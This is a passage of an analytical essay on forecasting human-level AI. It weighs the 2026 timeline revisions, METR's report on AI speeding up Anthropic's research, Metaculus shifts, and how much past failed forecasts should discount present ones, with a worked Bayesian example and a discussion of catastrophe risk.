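In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. They added two other methods. One projects the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. On these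 estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on present uplift. METR (2026) tried to measure this by timing software developers with and without AI. Developers who had taken part in an earlier round finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both error ranges included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4.

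| Present uplift | Source | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's new recruits | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The team admitted that its members might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing. They also said their dates now assumed development as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Only some of them had assumed this before, so part of any difference from earlier dates may come from the changed assumption.

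### The report from inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed within three months. METR reported on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's combined score on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The score's growth had gone from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR also tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives the resulting range for the speed-up as 1.1 to 2.9.

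METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even the fastest version of the authors' August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

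This was a response to new data, since they had not changed the milestone and had not yet worked out what was wrong with the model. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler projections ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering treats METR's estimate as correct, but a result that seemed so unlikely beforehand might be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to an acceleration of this size, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when it was not real, the chance that it is real rises only to 25%. If that error rate were 2%, the chance would rise to 63%. The size of the revision should therefore depend on how much the forecaster trusts METR.

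Outsiders have little evidence for deciding that. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company cut most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists limits that METR acknowledged. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Further automation of research could also make progress faster than the estimate implies.

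Earlier public evidence was mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged it too early to tell whether AI research was speeding itself up. The evidence that made the difference came from unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump in 2026 and no change in the general rate.

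Zvi accepts METR's finding but disagrees about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that people who were shocked by the report should have listened earlier to what the companies were saying. Kokotajlo's revisions lend this some support. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, but Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice in 2026, and then his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier too. Three moves are too few to prove that he was reacting too slowly.

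### Why Metaculus moved later

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The weaker one requires a single system that can, among other things, hold a convincing typed conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one adds a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Neither describes HLMI, since a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs.

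Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 forecasts on these questions had shrunk from 50 years ahead to five, or about 2030, even where the question included robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus's list showed August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stronger one, more than two years later than the 2025 forecast. AI improved quickly at software over the same period. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes during 2025.

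Part of the delay can be explained without any bad news. Just as a forecaster can honestly keep saying "twenty years", one who kept giving even odds within five years would have moved their date from early 2030 at the start of 2025 to mid-2031 by July 2026. That shift accounts for roughly half of the delay.

The robot requirement could explain the rest of the slip. Getting better at programming doesn't bring a machine closer to building a model car, so forecasters could have noticed rapid progress in software and still expected the full list of tests to take longer. If so, the date for the weaker question, which involves no robot, should have slipped less.

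Forecasters may also have changed their bridging assumptions. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told *The Guardian* that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. On this view, a longer software horizon is real progress but weaker evidence about other work than people had thought.

Public mood may also have moved the Metaculus date. Transformer describes public discussion in 2025 as preoccupied with whether AI was slowing down, partly because the gains were in coding tools that most people never used. The Metaculus date combines many people's forecasts without their reasons, so we can't tell from it how much each of these causes contributed. But the community can't just have been following METR's chart, because that would have moved the date earlier.

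### One graph and a small circle

By February 2026, METR's chart was itself affecting how people felt about AI progress. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) wrote that the whole tech world could seem to be hanging on updates to "one graph", and that the latest update had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". Five weeks later, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, citing the same data that had caused the alarm. We therefore can't tell from the timing whether the data or the alarm led to the change.

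The forecasters also depend on one another. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements, and METR has published a simplified version, by its researcher Thomas Kwa, of the AI Futures Project's model. In August Kokotajlo chose his doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and he used a private estimate of Greenblatt's as one guide to present uplift. Greenblatt thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra, who now works at METR, for comments on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which he examined Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

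The members of this circle do not all agree. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's forecast unlikely to come true, and before METR's report he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model but disagreed by more than two years about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Their reliance on the same data is a bigger problem than their shared opinions. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Kwa's estimate, the staff surveys and METR's report all rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

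Several well-known people shortened their timelines in November, mostly in reaction to the same report. Zvi lists the AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Their agreement shows that informed readers found the report convincing, but adds little to the evidence in it.

### Do the companies gain from early dates?

Anthropic had an interest in appearing to develop AI quickly. It planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as possibly the biggest ever. The company invited METR, supplied the data and decided what the public could read. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's employees also have reasons to believe in their products. In October,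 those using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

A company can benefit from making a promise that isn't a firm forecast. In October 2025, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company aimed internally to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might completely fail to do so.

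But some of what the companies and their former staff say runs against their interests. Dario Amodei called for slower progress while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", whereas a company exaggerating to attract investors would be expected to overstate it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.

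These examples make it hard to explain early dates as mere salesmanship, but they don't rule out self-interest. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than its rivals would. A real sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still have the date wrong, and the people who warn most loudly often take their figures from the same few sources as everybody else.

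### What differs from 1960

Today's modellers have measured rates of progress, and they revise their dates when the rates change. Simon, by contrast, kept his chess forecast for seven years while programs barely improved. Kokotajlo changed his date for the Automated Coder twice in 2026 and published his reasons each time, so others could see that a shorter doubling time had moved the date more than a less demanding standard had. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had also moved its dates later, which was awkward for a group famous for the year 2027.

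The weakest step in present forecasts is from software and AI research to all other work. Simon's generation made a similar step, from logic and chess to "any work that a man can do". Present forecasters explain theirs in more detail, arguing that AI research will speed itself up, and METR's report is some evidence that this has begun. Nobody has yet shown that this speed-up leads to machines that can do every task.

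The evidence has become harder to check in one respect. The most important data behind the November 2026 revision belong to a company that has decided not to publish them, whereas anyone in 1957 could read the Logic Theorist's proofs.

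## How much should past forecasts change the weight given to present ones?

Simon expected machines to do all human work by 1980, and writers disagree about how much that should affect the weight given to forecasts that they will do it in the 2030s. Some discount present forecasts because the early ones failed, while others think the history is too thin to justify much of a discount. A few would move the forecast dates earlier, because recent forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. The researchers at RAND would rather use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures than argue about the date.

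### The case for a discount

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in April that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for 70 years it has always been harder than researchers thought (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

The argument doesn't depend on knowing what the next obstacle is. Simon's generation underestimated the combinatorial explosion, and enthusiasts for expert systems underestimated how many exceptions a simple rule needs. Present researchers have probably missed something too. LeCun thinks the obstacle is that language models can't predict what their actions will do in the physical world. He says that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. His own company has raised over $1 billion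 to build systems that make such predictions, so he has a stake in the answer.

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he finds that they have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He believes people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. He also admits that he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject.

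Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong and did harm by giving AI companies free publicity and encouraging the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival.

People who argue for a discount often rely on lists of failures, which can mislead. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for one that came true. Its list includes the sentence from *Life* that Minsky denied saying but doesn't mention the denial, and it dates Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1965. A deeper problem with any list of HLMI forecasts is that, until HLMI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong. That would be true even if HLMI were coming next year and most current forecasters had the date right. A success rate of zero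 therefore shows that the early forecasters expected HLMI too soon, but not how often the forecasts still open will succeed.

Sceptics have a poor record as well. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu had earlier found that futurists, including Kurzweil, were generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. Someone who discounts optimists' forecasts because of past failures should also discount those of confident sceptics.

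A forecaster can also be very sceptical without using the track record. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 machines would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
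|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
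| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Raising the running-cost figure from 16% to 80% would raise it only to 2%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had an 80% chance, the result would be 11%. It is also hard to keep assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded when estimating the later ones. For example, once machines can learn any job quickly, they might help to build the robots. The method has the advantage that critics can dispute each number separately, and none of the numbers depends on what Simon said in 1960.

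### The case that the history is weak evidence

Muehlhauser began his study with the common view that AI has been over-hyped so often that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic too. He decided not to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the published forecasts, because there are few forecasts and they come mostly from a few connected groups. Grace's work also supports caution about such conclusions, since she found both the misread spreadsheet column and the caution of many computer scientists in 1972.

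On Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, the past failures are also closer to a single false alarm than to a long series. He found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, when hopes of HLMI within a few decades were common, and people have since exaggerated some of its best-known forecasts. The forecasters of that period knew each other and had seen the same programs. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems rather than HLMI.

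He adds that the failure was well known and that researchers remembered it. When funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger ones against claiming too much. If researchers learned from the first failure, a confident forecast made afterwards deserves more weight than one made in 1960. That lesson may have faded, since few people working in AI today were working in it then.

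A single episode in which several of the field's leaders were wrong by decades is weak evidence, but it still gives some reason for caution. A thin record does not show that forecasters have become reliable.

### The case for earlier dates

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, since nearly everyone in Todd's comparison except company leaders expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. His rule of thumb for those leaders amounts to multiplying their lead times by one to three, so "two years" would become two to six. He tested the rule only on short forecasts, so it may not hold for longer ones.

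Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes a larger change of mind. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and wrote an article expressing dismay at how much they discussed AI. He had assumed that if AI mattered, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had believed, and he trusts the people he criticised much more. One of his examples is a 2024 essay that projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when actual investment was on track to reach $650 to $700 billion.

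Matthews discloses that he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. His evidence is selective, as a list of failed forecasts is, but it favors successes. The people he remembers from 2015 include a co-founder of Anthropic and the founder of a well-known research group, and he would be less likely to remember someone whose bet on AI came to nothing. He mentions the Extropians, who were among the futurists who wrote many of the 1990s forecasts, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. He also credits the people he met with being open to the idea that AI could become hugely important, which is easier to get right than a date. As Hanania argues, people who were right about how fast AI would improve may still be wrong about growth and jobs.

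Correcting towards earlier dates also risks counting the same surprise twice. AI researchers have already moved their even-odds date from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. A reader who takes off another ten years because progress has been faster than expected has to believe that researchers still haven't adjusted enough.

### Choosing what to compare with

All these arguments depend on comparing present forecasts with past ones. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many groups of similar cases, and these can have very different base rates.

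| Comparison | What happened | Correction it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of general machine intelligence from the 1950s and 1960s | Those with dates that have passed were too early | Later |
| Forecasts of AI test scores since 2022 | Most were too cautious | Earlier |
| Forecasts of driverless cars | Cars drove themselves in a few places years before they spread | Later, at least for effects on the economy |
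| Moravec's forecast of cheap computing power | It came true roughly on time | Little or none |

Brooks prefers the comparison with cars, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) he likens the excitement of 2023, when people saw ChatGPT as a step towards imminent AGI, to the excitement about self-driving cars when he made his predictions. The comparison also suggests checking how much human help a machine needs before judging that it can do a job. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Brooks explains that the cars were sending requests for human staff to confirm what they should do, and there weren't enough staff to answer.

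There is no rule for choosing the right comparison, but the causes of the earlier errors help. Present forecasters have the measured rates of progress that Simon lacked, but like him they assume that success in a few fields will carry over to everything else. A reader could therefore trust a forecast of next year's test scores, give less weight to a date for automated research, and give even less to a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

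### Experts who never learn whether they were right

Psychologists have studied when expert judgement deserves trust. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau found that livestock judges and chess masters tended to judge well, but clinical psychologists and stockbrokers did not. He attributed much of the difference to features of the task, such as whether it repeats and gives feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the subject is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice with feedback.

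Someone forecasting HLMI meets neither condition, because nobody has seen it arrive before. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so failing their conditions counts heavily against a researcher who simply feels that HLMI is twenty years away, and less against one who extends a measured trend, which others can check. Failing them is also no reason to move the forecast date earlier or later, since a person without feedback can err towards caution as easily as towards hope.

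The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research is the best evidence on forecasting itself, but most of it concerns short periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous mostly asked about events one to six months away. In an earlier study, Tetlock asked experts about events up to 25 years ahead. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of the forecasts he called "long-term" covered three to five years. The experts' accuracy did decline towards chance, but by less than people suggest when they cite the study, as they sometimes do, to claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

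Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists' 25-year forecasts had been better than other forecasters' on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. So some foresight is possible over 25 years, at least about slow changes that have happened before.

Open Philanthropy also looked for other large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a program that can do IQ tests but nothing else. Precise forecasts could be hard to score too. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely said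 how confident they were, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. Even careful records become harder to use with time. Brooks retired his tables of predictions after eight and a half years, partly because many things had gone in directions that nobody expected.

Little is known about how accurate people's forecasts are more than ten years ahead. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

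### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the history could make. The numbers in this example are invented. HLMI is "near" if it will arrive within twenty years and "far off" otherwise. A period is "loud" if confident forecasts of HLMI are common and "quiet" if they are rare. The table gives the chance that a period will be loud, depending on what drives the forecasts.

| | HLMI is near | HLMI is far off |
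|---|---|---|
| Intellectual climate drives forecasts | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Evidence drives forecasts | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The calculation first uses the past to judge the forecasters, and then uses the forecasters to judge the present:

1. Before looking at the record, a reader thinks climate and evidence equally likely to drive forecasts, at 0.5 each.
2. The years from 1956 to 1973 were loud and HLMI was far off. The chance of this is 0.6 if climate drives forecasts and 0.1 if evidence does.
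3. The years from 1973 to about 1992 were quiet and HLMI was still far off. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for climate and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for evidence.
4. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for climate and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 for evidence. The chance that climate drives forecasts is now 0.12/(0.12 + 0.045), or 73%.
5. The present is loud. If HLMI is far off, the chance of this is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.46. If HLMI is near, it is 0.9.
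6. Suppose the reader had other grounds for giving a 20% chance that HLMI is near. The new figure is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.46), or 33%.

Different readings of the history change steps 2 to 4.

| How the reader treats the record | Chance that climate drives forecasts | Chance that HLMI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts forecasters completely | 0% | 69% |
| Ignores the record | 50% | 39% |
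| Counts one loud period and one quiet one | 73% | 33% |
| Counts the 1980s as loud, so two loud periods | 97% | 28% |
| Counts five loud forecasts as independent, and one quiet period | Over 99.9% | 27% |

The failures of the 1960s therefore lower the estimate from 39% to 33%. Treating five forecasts from one circle as five separate failures lowers it to 27%, still above the reader's initial 20%. In this example, even forecasters who follow the mood are somewhat more likely to be confident when HLMI is near (0.9) than when it is far off (0.6), so their confidence is still weak evidence that it is near. The row for complete trust is the outlier, and one period of confident forecasts that failed is enough to make it hard to defend.

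The starting estimate matters most. If it is 10% instead of 20%, the result is 18%, and if it is 50%, the result is 66%. The reader has to get the starting estimate from something other than the history of forecasts. If climate produces a loud period 30% of the time when HLMI is far off, instead of 60%, the result rises to 48%. The 0.1 hardly matters, since tripling it leaves the result at 33%.

The example assumes that whatever drove forecasts in 1960 still drives them. A reader who thinks today's modellers are too different for the old record to apply should use the row that ignores it. The example also treats forecasts as the only new information. Someone who has already raised the 20% after studying METR's measurements should not raise it again by the full amount because forecasters who used the same measurements are confident.

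### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues think planners can often avoid the argument. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI the same way, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their suggested triggers include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

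Whether this approach works depends on how much a precaution costs relative to the loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if HLMI is near but is wasted if HLMI is far off. It is worth taking when the chance that HLMI is near exceeds *C*/*L*. A precaution that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking at any chance above 10%, so every row of the table above leads to the same decision. If it costs 30, the disagreement about the 1960s affects the decision, because a reader who puts the chance at 33% should take the precaution and one who puts it at 27% should not.

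Many precautions keep some of their value even if HLMI is far off, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. Governments can use people who understand AI, and ways of testing it, whatever happens. But Sarma and colleagues also give reasons not to prepare for everything. Regulating too early can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted as a result. If a small chance of catastrophe were enough to justify a precaution, almost any expense could be justified.

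Scenario planning reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it, because budgets are limited and someone has to choose among the scenarios. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for a trigger may fail if HLMI comes quickly. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the paper. Using those models is somewhat at odds with the advice, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

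### From dates to risk

Doubts about dates do not carry over directly to estimates of risk. Leaving aside disasters caused by lesser systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year is roughly

(chance of HLMI by that year) × (chance of catastrophe if HLMI exists)

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe, for a combined chance of 5%. If reading about Simon and Good persuades them to lower the 50% to 30%, the combined chance falls to 3%. The 10% stays the same because the missed dates of the 1960s are evidence about how hard such machines are to build, not about what they would do. A delay could lower the 10% by giving researchers more time to make AI safe, but that needs a separate argument. AI Impacts' main risk question has no deadline, so a later date affects the answer even less.

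A forecaster can also become less sure of a date without expecting a later one. In his lecture published in 1959, Good guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1½. Suppose a forecaster today makes the same guess and thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies in that range, from 13 to 30 years. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of HLMI within ten years is 4%, and so is the chance that it takes more than forty. If the record of past forecasts then persuades the forecaster to double the factor to 3, the range becomes 7 to 60 years, and both chances rise to 26%. The forecaster now has much more reason to prepare for an early arrival, although the middle of the forecast is still twenty years.

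People often skip these steps in public debate. Garrison Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for *MIT Technology Review*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. He quotes two White House advisers, David Sacks, who said that the forecasts of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan, who said that the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong. A disappointing model is some evidence against HLMI arriving early, but hardly any evidence about what happens once HLMI exists, and most people who warn of catastrophe expect it only after that.

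A Townhall article similarly argues that if Hinton could be so wrong about radiologists, whose field is close to his own, politicians who know less should not pass sweeping rules. But Hinton was wrong mainly about how hospitals would respond to cheaper scans, and he says regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading them. If experts can't foresee the effects of AI, nobody can be confident that it will be harmless. Whether to pass rules then depends on how much harm could come from acting and from waiting.

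LeCun rejects the risk of extinction as well as the early dates. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says they have made some high-school students depressed. That harm is a good reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. His doubts about language models don't settle that question either, because he is trying to build a different kind of machine that could reach human level.

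Researchers seem to treat the timing of HLMI and its risk as separate questions, since their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5% in 2023 even though their forecast dates moved much earlier. There are good reasons to distrust the 5% estimate, but they come from the risk surveys, not from the history of missed dates.

The history cannot support the risk estimates either, since an opinion does not become more likely to be true because people have held it for fifty years. About half of the computer scientists polled in 1972 thought the risk of an eventual takeover by machines was more than negligible, so the worry is much older than ChatGPT and the companies that now sell AI. But those scientists had never seen a machine capable of a takeover.
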